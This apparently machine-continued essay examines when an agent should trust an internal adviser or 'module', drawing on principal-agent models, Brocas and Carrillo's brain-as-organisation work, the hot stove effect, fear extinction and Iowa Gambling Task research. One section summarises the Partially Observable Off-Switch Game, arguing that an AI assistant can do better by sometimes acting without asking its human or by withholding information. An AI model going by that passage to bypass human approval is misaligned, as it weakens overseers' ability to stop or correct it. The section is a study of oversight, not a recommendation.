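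Suppose she is informed 40 per cent of the time whatever she does, perhaps from past experience. If she gives him formal authority, she can suggest a project only when he has none of his own. If her favourite is worth half as much to him as his own, he now becomes informed 80 per cent of the time. Her payoff rises from 0.688 to 0.72, so she is better off without the right to overrule him.

With the same numbers, a subordinate without formal authority would also hide anything that made it easier for his superior to investigate. The right to override therefore loses information in another way, besides making the module's advice vague, as it did with the cash reserve. But once the subordinate has the right to decide, he wants her to be better informed, because her suggestions help him when he knows nothing.

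Aghion and Tirole point out that a boss may benefit from having too much to do or too little time. She can't credibly promise not to overrule a subordinate when she knows better, but if she is overloaded she will seldom know better, so the subordinate has more reason to work hard. The buyer probably has no such reason to avoid overruling her hunch, because a hunch can't be motivated to work harder.

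### When an assistant should act without asking

The boss and her subordinate want different things. But even when both parties want the same thing, it can be best for the better-informed one to act without permission, as Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. Their model has a human and an AI assistant who receive the same payoff. The assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or ask the human, who can then let it act or switch it off. In an earlier model, the human knew everything the assistant knew, and the assistant never had a reason to avoid the off switch. Garber and colleagues let each side know something the other doesn't.

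In the first example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code for the job, equally likely to be old or modern, and only the assistant knows which. Old code gains 3 on version 1.0 and loses 1 on version 2.0. Modern code gains 5 on version 2.0 but loses 5 on version 1.0 because it crashes the computer.

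If the assistant always waits, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0 she expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and refuses. On version 2.0 she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and agrees. Their average payoff over the four cases is 1. If the assistant instead runs old code at once and waits only when the code is modern, their average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant then sometimes runs old code on version 2.0, but this loses only 1.

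A second example shows that the assistant may wait less often when the human knows more. The operating system now has three equally likely versions, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B.

| Version | Payoff from code A | Payoff from code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose first that the human can see only whether the version number begins with 1 or 2. If it begins with 1, running the code loses 0.75 on average, so she refuses. If it begins with 2, she agrees. The assistant does best by waiting with both types of code, and the average payoff is 1.

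Then the human learns the full version number. Her best policy is to refuse on 1.0 and agree on 1.1 and 2.0. This is always right for code B, but for code A it is wrong on 1.0, where she turns down a gain of 1, and on 1.1, where she accepts a loss of 2. The assistant doesn't know the version, so it can't prevent the loss, but it can get the gain by running code A without asking. It now waits only with code B, and the average payoff rises to 8/6, or about 1.33. If it had kept waiting with both, the average would have been about 1.17.

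The extra information made the human a better judge of code B but a worse judge of code A, so the assistant should ask her only about code B. Garber and colleagues also describe waiting as a form of communication. When the assistant asks only about code B, the human can infer from the question that the code is type B. She would give the same answers here without that inference, but if code A lost 3.5 on version 1.1 instead of 2, she would refuse on that version unless she could work out that the code was type B.

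The conflict disappears if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, because that side can then make every decision. It also disappears if the assistant can tell the human everything it has seen, because it can then always wait. But when the assistant can tell the human only part of what it has seen, letting it send one more message can make it wait less, as Garber and colleagues show with constructed cases.

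Giving the human or the assistant more information never lowers the payoff if both then behave optimally. This guarantee fails if the human infers nothing from the assistant's decision to ask her. Giving her more information can then leave both worse off, so the assistant may have a reason to withhold it.

How often a module asks for permission is therefore a poor measure of how well it serves the agent. A module that asked about everything could do worse for her than one that asked only when her answer was likely to be right. This result comes from a one-round game with a rational human, and it depends on the module and the agent having the same payoff and on asking carrying no penalty. Garber and colleagues warn that the payoff in such a model may leave out some of what people care about, in which case a policy that maximises it can still be bad for them. If the module had different aims,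 it might act without asking in exactly the cases the agent would have wanted to stop.

### Governing a part that knows more

An agent who can't see what her module knows may still be able to set rules for it. *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2008) models a person as an organisation whose manager knows less than the part it manages. The manager is a far-sighted system that cares about the present and the future. It manages a short-sighted system that cares only about the present but alone knows how valuable consumption is right now.

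Brocas and Carrillo's slides for a 2005 version set this out over two dates. At each date the short-sighted system wants to maximise

*θu(c)* − *n*,

where *c* is consumption, *n* is the amount of work, *u* measures the satisfaction from consumption, and *θ* is how much that satisfaction is worth at the time. The far-sighted system wants to maximise the sum of these payoffs over both dates. If it could see *θ*, it would choose consumption accordingly and make the person work as hard as possible at the first date, because savings earn interest. How much she worked at that date would then have nothing to do with how much she consumed.

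But the far-sighted system can't see *θ*, and if it granted more consumption whenever the short-sighted system reported a high value, that system would always report one. So the far-sighted system ties consumption to work. Brocas and Carrillo's 2006 working paper summarises the rule as "work more today if you want to consume more today". Suppose a large meal instead of a small one is worth 5 to the short-sighted system on a day of real need and 2 on any other day, and the extra work reduces its payoff by 3. It will then choose the extra work and the large meal only on days of real need, even though the far-sighted system can't see which days those are.

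Requiring extra work in exchange for more consumption is less useful if the short-sighted system's motivation is distorted. If the smell of a bakery makes it want cake as much as real hunger would, it will do the extra work in either case. For a version of the model with biased motivation, Brocas and Carrillo find that the best rule is a cap on consumption, or "consume what you want, just don't abuse". Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo also arrive at caps in *Resource Allocation in the Brain*, which models several brain systems that compete for limited resources and each know their own needs.

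These models are not evidence that brains contain such rules. In the 2005 slides, Brocas and Carrillo said neuroscience supported the conflict between the two systems and the limits on what each can learn from the other. They listed the hierarchy as a modelling choice with no evidence yet, along with the assumption that the short-sighted system holds the private information.

### Why a rule can beat judging each case

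Even so, the cap shows how a standing rule can be better for an agent than deciding each case on its merits. Suppose a module chooses how much a woman eats, and over 100 days its requests are as follows:

- On 90 days it asks for one, two or three portions, 30 days each, and the amount is exactly what she needs.
- On eight days the smell of a bakery makes it ask for six portions when three would be right. Eating six costs her 20.
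- On two days she has walked so far that she really does need six. Eating only three costs her 40.

She can see how much the module asks for but not why. If she always follows it, she loses 8 × 20 = 160. If she eats two portions every day, and a wrong portion on an ordinary day loses her 3, she loses 180 on the ordinary days alone. With a cap of three portions, she loses 2 × 40 = 80. The cap works because she follows the module when it is reliable and restricts it only when its requests are usually distorted.

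Alternatively, she could judge each request for six portions separately. Let *q* be the chance that she correctly identifies why the module is asking, whichever kind of day it is. Every mistake costs her 20 on a bakery day and 40 on a walking day, so her expected loss is

(160 + 80)(1 − *q*) = 240(1 − *q*).

This is less than 80 only if *q* is above two thirds. If she is right 60 per cent of the time, she loses 96 and would do better with the cap. She may well judge poorly, since she decides while she can smell the cake.

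An ideal judge who knew she was right only 60 per cent of the time would avoid this trap. She would give her impression so little weight that she refused every request for six portions, which amounts to keeping the cap. By Good's theorem, free evidence can't lower her expected utility if she uses it properly. So in this example, a rule based only on the size of the request beats individual judgement if the judge overestimates her ability to tell the days apart, or if judging takes effort.

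Effort alone can decide whether the cap is better. If she is right 80 per cent of the time, her expected loss from mistakes is 48. But if the effort of each of the ten judgements adds a loss of 4, her total expected loss is 88, and the cap is better again. *Value computation and modulation* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2021) includes such effort in a later model of eating. One brain system computes a food's value from an attribute such as taste, and another can adjust that value for an attribute such as health, but the adjustment takes effort.

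If the module responds to her behaviour, she has a further reason to prefer the rule. When she sometimes grants large requests, a module that plans ahead can gain by making bakery days look like walking days, which lowers *q*. A fixed cap removes that incentive, but she has to keep to it even on the two days when she really needs six portions. Otherwise the module will learn to produce more days like them.

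A rule can include exceptions as long as they depend on something she can observe. If she allows six portions on any day when her pedometer shows a long walk, she loses nothing on walking days, and the cap still applies on bakery days. The exception resembles Brocas and Carrillo's link between consumption and work, because the module can't get the extra food without the walk. But on a bakery day the module might make her take a long walk just to get more cake, so she should set the distance high enough that this rarely happens.

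All of this assumes she can enforce the cap once the food is in front of her. If her hand reaches for the cake before she can stop it, a rule about portions is useless. She then needs a rule about something she still controls, such as which street she walks down or how much cake she keeps in the house.

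## What if the module's warnings come from learned negative values?

A bad experience can distort a module's advice for years, much longer than the hour or so that the smell of a bakery distorts its requests. Suppose the buyer once bought a family-run firm that failed, and now feels dread whenever another comes up for sale. Her module has acquired a *learned negative value*, which is a low estimate of an option that comes from bad outcomes and steers behaviour away from that option. Her dread may be justified for family firms in general, but it can't help her choose among them because she would feel it about any of them.

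She can also learn a negative value for the module itself. If she once followed a hunch and lost money, she may stop listening to her hunches. Here she has learned to avoid a kind of advice, whereas the dread makes her avoid a kind of business. Either estimate may be too low and can stay that way, because someone who avoids an option stops getting the evidence that could correct her opinion of it.

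### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain remarked that once a cat has sat on a hot stove lid, it will never sit on a hot one again, but it won't sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect and use it to explain behaviour that people usually attribute to character, such as risk aversion or unwillingness to change.

An agent who overrates an option keeps choosing it and soon finds out that it is worse than she thought. If she underrates it, she avoids it and doesn't find out that it is better than she thought. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to agents who choose an option less often after a bad start but still try it sometimes.

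Choosing an option less often after a bad result is enough to make people undervalue it on average. Suppose each try gains or loses 1 with equal chance, so the option's true value is 0. People who win the first time try it nine more times, and people who lose try it only once more. If each person estimates the option's value by averaging their results, the expected estimate is 0.1 for winners and −0.5 for losers. Across both groups, the average estimate is −0.2, even though nobody has misread a result.

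The effect depends on the agent learning only from the results of the options it chooses. Someone who decides not to buy a share can look up its price a year later and discover that her fear of it was mistaken. But a buyer who turns down a small firm seldom learns how it would have done under her management.

She therefore tests a warning only by overriding it and a recommendation to buy only by following it. As a result, the two kinds of learned negative value behave differently. If she trusts a mistaken dread of family firms, she never buys one, so the dread persists. If she wrongly distrusts her module's warnings, she goes ahead with the deals it warns her about and can learn from the losses to listen to it. But if she wrongly distrusts its encouragement, she turns down the deals it likes and never finds out how good they were.

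### Giving up on good advice

Suppose a module recommends a series of bets. Each one gains 1 with chance 0.6 and loses 1 with chance 0.4, so following the module gains 0.2 per bet on average. The agent doesn't know these chances. She keeps a running total and permanently stops following the module as soon as the total falls below zero.

Let *r* be the chance that she ever gives up. She loses the first bet with chance 0.4 and quits at once. Otherwise she is 1 ahead, and to quit she must first fall back to zero and then fall one further. Each of those falls has the same chance *r*, because the bets never change. So

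*r* = 0.4 + 0.6*r*².

The solutions are 1 and 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. The second is correct, because her total tends to rise and she may never fall below zero. Two thirds of such agents therefore abandon advice that would have made them money.

Most agents who quit do so early. Forty in every 100 agents quit after a single bet, and those who quit last five bets on average. Over 100 bets, an agent who always followed the module would expect to gain 20. The agents who quit each lose 1, while those still following gain about 24 on average, which is more than the advice is worth because only the lucky ones are left. The average over all agents is about 7.3. If asked about the module, two thirds of the agents would truthfully report that it had lost them money.

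More patience helps, but the agent loses more if the advice is bad. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that every bet has a 0.6 chance of winning (the advice is good) or that every bet has a 0.4 chance (the advice is bad). After one loss, her credence that the advice is good falls to 0.4, and the next bet has an expected value of −0.04. She should take it anyway if many bets lie ahead. With 100 bets ahead, an agent who quits when her running total reaches −1 expects to gain about 3.2, while one who quits at −5, the best fixed limit, expects to gain about 6.5.

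Even at that limit, about 13 per cent of agents with a good module abandon it. They aren't irrational, because a rule that never abandoned good advice would never abandon bad advice either. So a mistaken aversion doesn't prove that the person who has it learned badly.

### Learned values and rigid responses

A learned value can mislead even when it is accurate. *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) starts by distinguishing two ways of learning. In instrumental learning, an animal learns which acts bring a reward. In Pavlovian learning, it learns that a cue predicts a reward that will come whatever the animal does, and it responds to the cue in a fixed way, usually by approaching it.

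Pigeons will peck at a lit key that predicts food. In a 1969 experiment, Williams and Williams withheld the food on every trial in which the pigeon pecked. The birds pecked less but did not stop, so they missed food they would have received by not pecking.

Dayan and colleagues model this as a competition. Suppose a pigeon has learned that waiting brings a reward of 1 and pecking brings 0. Its tendency to wait depends on

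(1 − *ω*)(*q*(wait) − *q*(peck)) − *ωv*,

where each *q* is the learned value of an act, *v* is the average reward the bird has come to expect, and *ω* is the weight of the Pavlovian response. If *ω* is 0.2, the simulated bird ends up waiting on nearly every trial. If *ω* is 0.8, it waits on only about 40 per cent. The last term also means that the bird's success works against it. The more food it gets by waiting, the more it expects when the key lights up, and the stronger its urge to peck.

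In this model, the Pavlovian system predicts food correctly and values it as the rest of the bird does, but it has only a small, rigid set of responses. One of these is approaching food, which is normally a good way to get it but doesn't work in this situation. A module can thus give bad advice even when it is well informed and shares the agent's goals.

### Chicks that had to walk away from food

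Dayan and colleagues cite an experiment that produced the same sort of failure. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put 40 hungry young chicks, one at a time, in a straight runway with a familiar food cup. As each chick moved, a machine moved the cup in the same direction. For 20 chicks, the cup moved twice as far as the chick did. A chick that walked 10 cm towards the cup ended up 10 cm further away, so it could reach the food only by walking away from it. For the other 20, the cup moved half as far as the chick, which only made the walk longer.

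In each group of 20 chicks, half saw only the cup move, and the other half saw all the visible surroundings move with it. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup each time.

| How far the cup moved | Success when only the cup moved | Success when everything moved |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as far as the chick | 35% | 22% |
| Half as far as the chick | 99% | 94% |

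The chicks in the first row kept chasing the cup away. When Hershberger switched the machine off after the last trial, every group reached the food at least 96 per cent of the time, so the chicks could still walk to a cup and wanted the food.

One chick found a way round the problem. It stood sideways with its neck stretched, looked at the wall above the cup, and sidestepped until it was level with a piece of glitter tape that marked the cup's position. Then it lowered its head and ate. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. Whenever it lowered its head in the wrong place and saw the cup, it chased the cup away as the other chicks did. It succeeded by controlling what it looked at, since it could not override the urge to approach.

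The experiment is weaker evidence about learned values than Dayan and colleagues' use of it suggests. Hershberger himself explained the result by feedback. On his account, a chick chooses something to bring closer rather than choosing its steps, and its legs move automatically to reduce the gap. This fails when the gap grows with every step. If he is right, the chicks failed mainly because of how they carried out their choice, not because of the value they put on the food.

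The experiment also concerned attraction, except for one chick that came to fear the cup after the cup struck it several times. Fleeing failed, as chasing had, because the cup followed at twice the chick's speed. The chick kept running past the cup to the end of the runway, seven times on its worst trial.

Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that few experiments set learned aversions directly against an animal's interests. A reward nearly always makes an animal approach, but a threat can make it withdraw, freeze or fight, so it is harder to design a task that punishes the natural response to a threat. They mention a report that squirrel monkeys punished for biting a restraining leash tended to bite it more.

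### Refusing to think past a large loss

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) found a reflex of this kind, triggered by losses, in human planning. They showed 46 volunteers six boxes on a screen. From each box, a volunteer could press one of two keys to move to one of two others, and every move gained or lost a known amount. On each trial, the volunteer had to plan two to eight moves to make as much as possible.

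Eight moves allow 256 sequences, which is too many to work through in one's head. One shortcut, which Huys and colleagues call pruning, is to stop considering a sequence as soon as it includes a large loss. Suppose one move loses 70 and the next gains 140. Together they gain 70, but a person who stops thinking at the loss will value the sequence at −70 and reject it.

The large loss was 140, 100 or 70, depending on the group. Pruning cost nothing in the 140 group, because there was always an equally good sequence that avoided the loss. It cost money in the other two groups, and it cost the most in the 70 group. If people pruned because it paid, the 70 group should have pruned least.

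To measure pruning, Huys and colleagues fitted a model that estimated how likely each person was to stop thinking ahead after a large loss and after any other move. Stopping was more likely after a large loss for 14 of 15 people in the group whose large loss was 70, 12 of 16 in the group where it was 100 and 14 of 15 in the group where it was 140. The probability of stopping after a large loss did not differ detectably between the groups. The model matched 91 per cent of choices.

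Ordinary dislike of losses doesn't account for the pruning. The volunteers weighed a large loss about 1.4 times as heavily as an equal gain, but the evidence for pruning remained when the model allowed for that. The claim that pruning is a reflex depends more heavily on the model. In the raw choices, people in the group that lost 140 avoided large losses more than the others, which looks as though they pruned when doing so lost them little. According to the fitted model, the same amount of pruning in every group can produce this pattern, because a loss of 140 is itself worse than a loss of 70.

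The volunteers made a similar mistake with a learned attraction. One box usually led to the largest reward. When they had one move left and could not collect that reward, they should have gone elsewhere and gained 20. On about 40 per cent of such trials, they moved to the favoured box anyway and lost 20.

A person who prunes never considers what follows a loss, so she can't discover by reasoning that it was worth bearing, just as Twain's cat avoids every stove and never learns that a cold one is safe. The buyer could counter pruning by working out on paper what would happen after a bad first year, instead of asking herself whether she can face one. In a related prediction, Dayan and colleagues say Pavlovian responses should be easier to eliminate when a person explicitly works out the consequences of her acts than when she acts from habit.

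### How avoidance keeps a fear alive

The hot stove effect is hardest to notice when the agent still meets the feared thing, but only with a precaution in place. Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues (2009), in *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs*, taught people to fear neutral stimuli by pairing them with electric shocks, and to avoid the shock by pressing a button. They then repeatedly presented one of the feared stimuli without shocks, and only one of the two groups could press the button.

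Finally, everyone faced the stimulus with no button. The people who had gone without the button before no longer expected a shock, and their skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with fear, had fallen. Those who had been able to press it still expected the shock and reacted strongly.

These people may have been reasoning well. If the button would have prevented any shock, the absence of shocks is no evidence of safety. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.8 that a light is dangerous, meaning that it brings a shock half the time. After five trials without a button or a shock, her credence should fall to about 0.11. If she presses a button that always works, it should stay at 0.8 however many trials pass without a shock. If the button only halves the risk, it should fall to about 0.49 after five such trials. If she made a mistake, it was in pressing the button every time rather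 than in her reasoning about the results.

The calculation fits the later results of *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?*, which compared precautions that ruled out the threat with precautions that only reduced it. Precautions that ruled out the threat prevented people from unlearning their fear in both of its experiments, while those that only reduced the threat did not do so consistently.

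Two other studies also link avoidance to fear, but on their own they don't show that avoidance kept the fear going, because people who are more afraid to begin with will also avoid more. Rattel et al. (2020), in *Sensation seeking and neuroticism*, let 163 women choose between a long detour and a shortcut that might bring a shock. Those who took the detour more often also had higher expectations of shock and stronger reactions afterwards. *Escape the bear and fall to the lion* found a similar association between avoidance and skin responses in 53 people. Lovibond and colleagues' result is stronger evidence because they controlled who could avoid the shock.

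Not every experiment finds the effect. *A dimensional measure of safety behavior* let people avoid a shock to varying degrees and unexpectedly found no difference between its groups. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* also reports a negative result, and cites reports that patients are more willing to endure exposure treatment, in which they face what they fear, if they can rely on some precaution.

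Losing the fear may not end the avoidance either. *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* (Vervliet and Indekeu, 2015) reported that people kept taking low-effort precautions after their fear had faded. When a precaution takes almost no effort, the agent has little reason to find out whether she still needs it.

### Parts that protect

Internal Family Systems, a school of psychotherapy, attributes learned aversions to *protectors*, parts of the mind that exist to prevent a past harm from happening again. Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* describes a version in which one part makes ordinary plans, and a protector overrides it when a plan seems to lead back towards that harm.

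His example is a man called Eric, who has a series of protectors, each dealing with a problem that the one before it caused. Eric learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe, so one protector makes him agree to every request. As an adult he takes on far too much, so a second keeps him away from people who might ask for things. That doesn't work well enough, so a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for breaking his promises.

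Sotala allows that the protector may be keeping the person out of real danger. In that case, the person feels irrational only because the planning part can't detect what the protector prevents. The protector goes wrong when circumstances have changed, as when Eric leaves his childhood home. Sotala suggests that recalling the original events and reevaluating them can then relax the protector.

Eric is an invented case, and the theory goes well beyond the evidence offered for it. The research on competing bids for action that Sotala also cites fits many explanations of why people keep bad habits. The button experiment supports a narrower claim that doesn't depend on protectors existing: because Eric never refuses a request, he never finds out that refusing has become safe.

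People who use this model of the mind disagree about whether a part can want something that is bad for the person. Some suspect that it can, for example by wanting revenge or wanting a drug for its own sake. Others reply that, in their experience, a harmful wish has always turned out to be a misguided way of getting something worthwhile. They compare the part to a toddler who can't see why a game is dangerous. On this view, the person may still refuse the part, but should do so for the sake of what the part cares about.

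The optimistic reply is hard to test, because with enough ingenuity one can trace almost any wish to some worthwhile end. The pigeon's urge to peck serves a good end and still makes it lose food, so serving a good end isn't enough reason for an agent to follow a module. But the remedy does depend on whether the module shares the agent's goals. New evidence can correct a module that is wrong about how to reach a shared goal, but if the module has a different goal, the agent needs the kind of limits that work for a biased adviser.

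### Overriding in order to learn

An agent who suspects that an aversion is out of date can override it once to see what happens. This can be rational even if she thinks the aversion is probably right.

Suppose the buyer's credence that her dread of family firms is mistaken is 0.2. If it is mistaken, each family firm she buys will gain her 10. If it is right, the first one will lose her 30, and she will buy no more. She will have *n* such opportunities, and one purchase is enough to settle the question. Overriding the dread is then worth

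0.2 × 10*n* − 0.8 × 30 = 2*n* − 24.

With a single opportunity, she expects to lose 22 by buying, so she should follow the dread, even though there is a one-in-five chance that it is keeping her from a good business. She should override it if she has 13 or more opportunities, because she can then use what she learns from the first purchase more often.

A cheaper test makes overriding worthwhile with considerably fewer opportunities. If she can first buy a tenth of a firm, gaining 1 or losing 3, three are enough. If she has to buy the whole firm but can sell it back and limit her loss to 8, she needs four.

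Eric is in a much better position to experiment than someone buying a business. He will receive hundreds more requests, whereas few people buy even four businesses. He could refuse a small favour, which would do him little harm if it went badly, and he could change his mind and agree an hour later. He should therefore try refusing, even if he is fairly sure that it is dangerous.

The test must also be able to reveal the danger. A right to sell the firm back limits the buyer's loss, but she still finds out whether the firm does badly. The button in Lovibond and colleagues' experiment prevented the shock, so participants who pressed it couldn't learn whether the shock would have come. If Eric refuses only people he knows won't mind, he will learn just as little. A precaution that makes the test bearable may be worth having, provided the bad outcome could still occur and the agent would notice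 it.

One purchase rarely settles the question, because a good family firm can fail and a bad one can have a lucky year. She may need several tests and a limit on her total losses, like the agent who gave up at −5. *Regret bounds*, which are guarantees about how much a learner can lose compared with some alternative policy, address the general problem. Her old aversion may also be correct. Players in the Iowa Gambling Task, a card experiment, learn to avoid decks that really do lose money.

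### When an aversion should stay uncorrected

The case for testing fails if one error would be fatal. Suppose the agent would lose 10,000 instead of 30 if she tested her aversion and it turned out to be correct. If her credence that it is mistaken is 0.2, she would need more than 4,000 opportunities to justify a test. It is still rational for her never to test it, even though she may well be avoiding something harmless.

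Experience is an especially poor guide to dangers that are severe and rare. Suppose a driver once had a near miss while overtaking on a blind bend, and has been afraid to do it ever since. Overtaking there saves time worth 1 to her, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a crash with a value of −10,000. On average, she would be about 9 worse off each time she did it.

If she overrode her fear 100 times, she would have about a 90 per cent chance of coming to no harm. Her fear would probably fade, and she might conclude that it had been foolish. But even if she had started with a credence of 0.5 that the danger was this great, 100 safe passes should lower it only to about 0.475. In the betting example, two thirds of agents wrongly gave up on good advice after a little bad luck. Here, nine drivers in ten would come to no harm, and they can wrongly learn from that to ignore the warning.

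She can get better evidence from accident records without taking the risk herself. About ten in 10,000 such manoeuvres by other drivers would end in a crash.

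## Do human hunches know more than the people who have them?

In most of the examples so far, we stipulated that the module knew something the agent didn't. Psychologists have tried to find out whether this is true of real hunches, most famously with the Iowa Gambling Task.

### Sweating before a bad card

A player starts with $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, choosing each from any of four decks. Every card wins something, but some also carry a loss. Two decks pay $100 a card, but their losses are so large that the player ends up down $250 on average over ten cards. The other two pay only $50 a card, but their losses are smaller, so the player ends up ahead $250 over ten. At the start, players don't know what the decks pay or lose, or when the game will end.

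In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) gave the game to healthy people and to patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. They measured how much the players' skin sweated before each choice. After 20 cards, and every ten cards after that, they stopped the game and asked players all they knew and how they felt about it.

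The healthy players began to sweat before risky choices, and began to prefer the good decks, before they could say which decks were good. On average they expressed a hunch at about the 50th card and understood the game at about the 80th. The patients never developed the sweating response, and they kept choosing badly even after some of them realised which decks were bad.

The experiment supported Antonio Damasio's *somatic marker hypothesis*, which says that bodily responses learned from past outcomes mark options as good or bad and help people choose, sometimes without their noticing. If the players' bodies responded to the bad decks before the players knew about them, then part of each player had better access to information than the player did.

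### Asking better questions

People asked a vague question may leave out things they know, especially things they are still unsure of. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, therefore repeated the experiment with 40 students. Half answered the original questions. The other half rated each deck, named the deck they would choose if they had to stick with one, and estimated how much each deck paid, how often it lost, and how much it lost.

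A player's own estimates of a deck's wins and losses imply an average result per card. If she thinks a deck pays $100 a card but costs her $1,250 on one card in ten, she should expect to lose an average of $25 a card.

Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice, judging each choice by the results the player had seen so far. They did this because the order of the cards was fixed and the $100 decks were ahead early in the game. One of those decks paid out nine times in a row before its first loss, of $1,250, so a player who had turned nine of its cards had won $900 and had no evidence against it.

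The students who answered the original questions behaved much as the earlier players had. Most of those who answered the detailed questions identified one of the two best decks every time the game stopped. That alone is not very impressive, because a guesser would be right half the time. But nearly everyone who chose well could also give figures that justified the choice. Only two players ever chose well and preferred a good deck without giving such figures. One seems to have played at random, and the other had described the decks in words that justified her choice.

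The players reported the best strategy more reliably than they followed it. The detailed questions don't seem to have taught them the strategy, since the two groups did about equally well overall.

This removes the main reason for thinking that a module knew more than the players did, but it doesn't prove that they based their choices on what they could report. Maia and McClelland acknowledge that a player might work out the figures she reports only when asked, while some other process guides her choices. The experiment also can't show what players knew before the first questions, which came after 20 cards.

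The game is also unusually easy to reason about. Players have as much time as they like, see every result as a number, and can keep rough track of four decks. The business buyer's unease about a seller's hesitation is harder to put into words, so her module might still contain information she is not aware of, even if the card players' modules did not.

### What was the sweating about?

In the original game, the bad decks also had the most variable results. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment by Tomb and colleagues in which the good decks' results varied most. Players in that experiment sweated more before choosing from the good decks, although they clearly preferred them.

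Damasio and his colleagues replied that the sweating might reflect a bad feeling in the first game and a good feeling in the second. If so, the player needs some other signal to know which feeling it is. Sweating before any high-stakes choice is a cue to pay attention, but it doesn't indicate which deck to choose.

*The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) defends the hypothesis on other grounds. The hypothesis's central claim, they write, is that emotional signals assist reasoning, whether or not the person is aware of the signals or already knows the facts. Their main evidence comes from patients who know what they should do but don't do it. They question whether conscious knowledge causes the sweating, since these patients have the knowledge but don't sweat.

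Maia and McClelland suggest that the injury may disconnect the patient's knowledge from both her choices and her sweating. They also cite an experiment in which Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at first. Patients then did about as well as healthy players, so their difficulty may be in giving up a choice that used to pay. Bechara and colleagues reply that giving it up requires an emotional "stop" signal, which they think the patients lack.

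If they are right, a feeling can help a person without giving her new information, by making her act on what she already knows. The buyer would then have a reason not to suppress her unease, but no reason to think it reflects anything she doesn't know. Bechara and colleagues also note that in some tasks, patients without normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people.

Other researchers doubt that the body plays much part. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that overwhelming evidence counts against bodily responses having an important role in producing emotions. A hunch could still be informative even if the sweating were only a by-product of a judgement the brain had already made.

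### Does it help to stop thinking?

The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues made the bolder claim that an unconscious process can solve a complex problem while a person thinks about something else. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks describe the standard experiment in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. Volunteers read facts about several imaginary cars, one at a time and in a jumbled order. Some then think about which car is best while others solve word puzzles, and then everyone chooses a car. In a 2006 study of this kind with four cars, 60 per cent of those who had been distracted chose the best one, compared with 25 per cent of those who had thought about it, the same rate expected from guessing.

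Other researchers had trouble repeating this result. In *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, Acker did not find the advantage in a test of 98 students and found little evidence for it across 17 experiments. In a larger analysis published in 2011, supporters of the theory concluded that the effect was real but depended on conditions such as how complex the choice was and how long people spent thinking.

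Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, then ran a large experiment under the conditions that the supporters' analysis had found most favourable. They asked 399 first-year psychology students in Amsterdam to choose one of four cars and one of four apartments, making one choice after thinking and the other after a three-minute word search. The best option had nine good features out of twelve, and the worst had three.

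Students picked the best option 61.9 per cent of the time after the word search and 58.2 per cent of the time after thinking, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nieuwenstein and colleagues calculated that the data were 7.83 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of the size supporters had reported. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should therefore now give the reported effect a probability of about 0.11. The data are much weaker evidence about whether there is a very small effect.

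They also analysed 61 results from published experiments and their own. Twelve significantly favoured distraction, four significantly favoured thinking, and 45 showed no significant difference. The results favouring distraction came from small studies. The average effect favoured distraction by 0.15 standard deviations, but it fell to 0.018 after a correction for studies that probably went unpublished because they found no effect.

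Newell and Shanks treat the large experiment as the last evidence needed to reject the theory. They overstate its range by saying it compared hard anagrams with an easy word search, when everyone who was distracted did the word search. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) found that attempts to show the effect in medical decisions had also given inconsistent results.

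Quick impressions may still be good even though this theory failed. Students who could think for as long as they liked took only 23 seconds on average and did about as well as those who had to spend three minutes. They may have formed most of their opinion while reading. But the experiment gives the buyer no reason to expect her module to keep analysing the accounts while she does a crossword.

### Can people say why they chose?

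Newell and Shanks make a general case against unconscious influences on decisions. They hold that a person is aware of the immediate basis of her choice, even if she doesn't know what led to it. For example, someone might order a garlic dish because she believes garlic is healthy, having forgotten that her mother told her so when she was a child. Her mother's remark explains the belief, but in their view the belief is the immediate basis of her choice, and she is aware of it.

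In an experiment by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, students tasted five jams and rated them. The ratings of students who first wrote down reasons for liking or disliking each jam correlated only 0.11 with experts' rankings, compared with 0.55 for students who wrote about something else. Newell and Shanks question the common interpretation that the real reasons for liking a jam are hidden from us, because the students' reasons closely matched their own ratings. Writing reasons may have changed which features the students considered, or they may have forgotten some of the tastes by the time they wrote.

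Nalini Ambady found a similar result using short video clips of teachers. People who had to give reasons judged the teachers' effectiveness much less accurately than people who answered at once, while counting backwards in nines during the clips did not reduce accuracy. Newell and Shanks accept that giving reasons can make such judgements worse, but deny that this proves the original judgement was unconscious.

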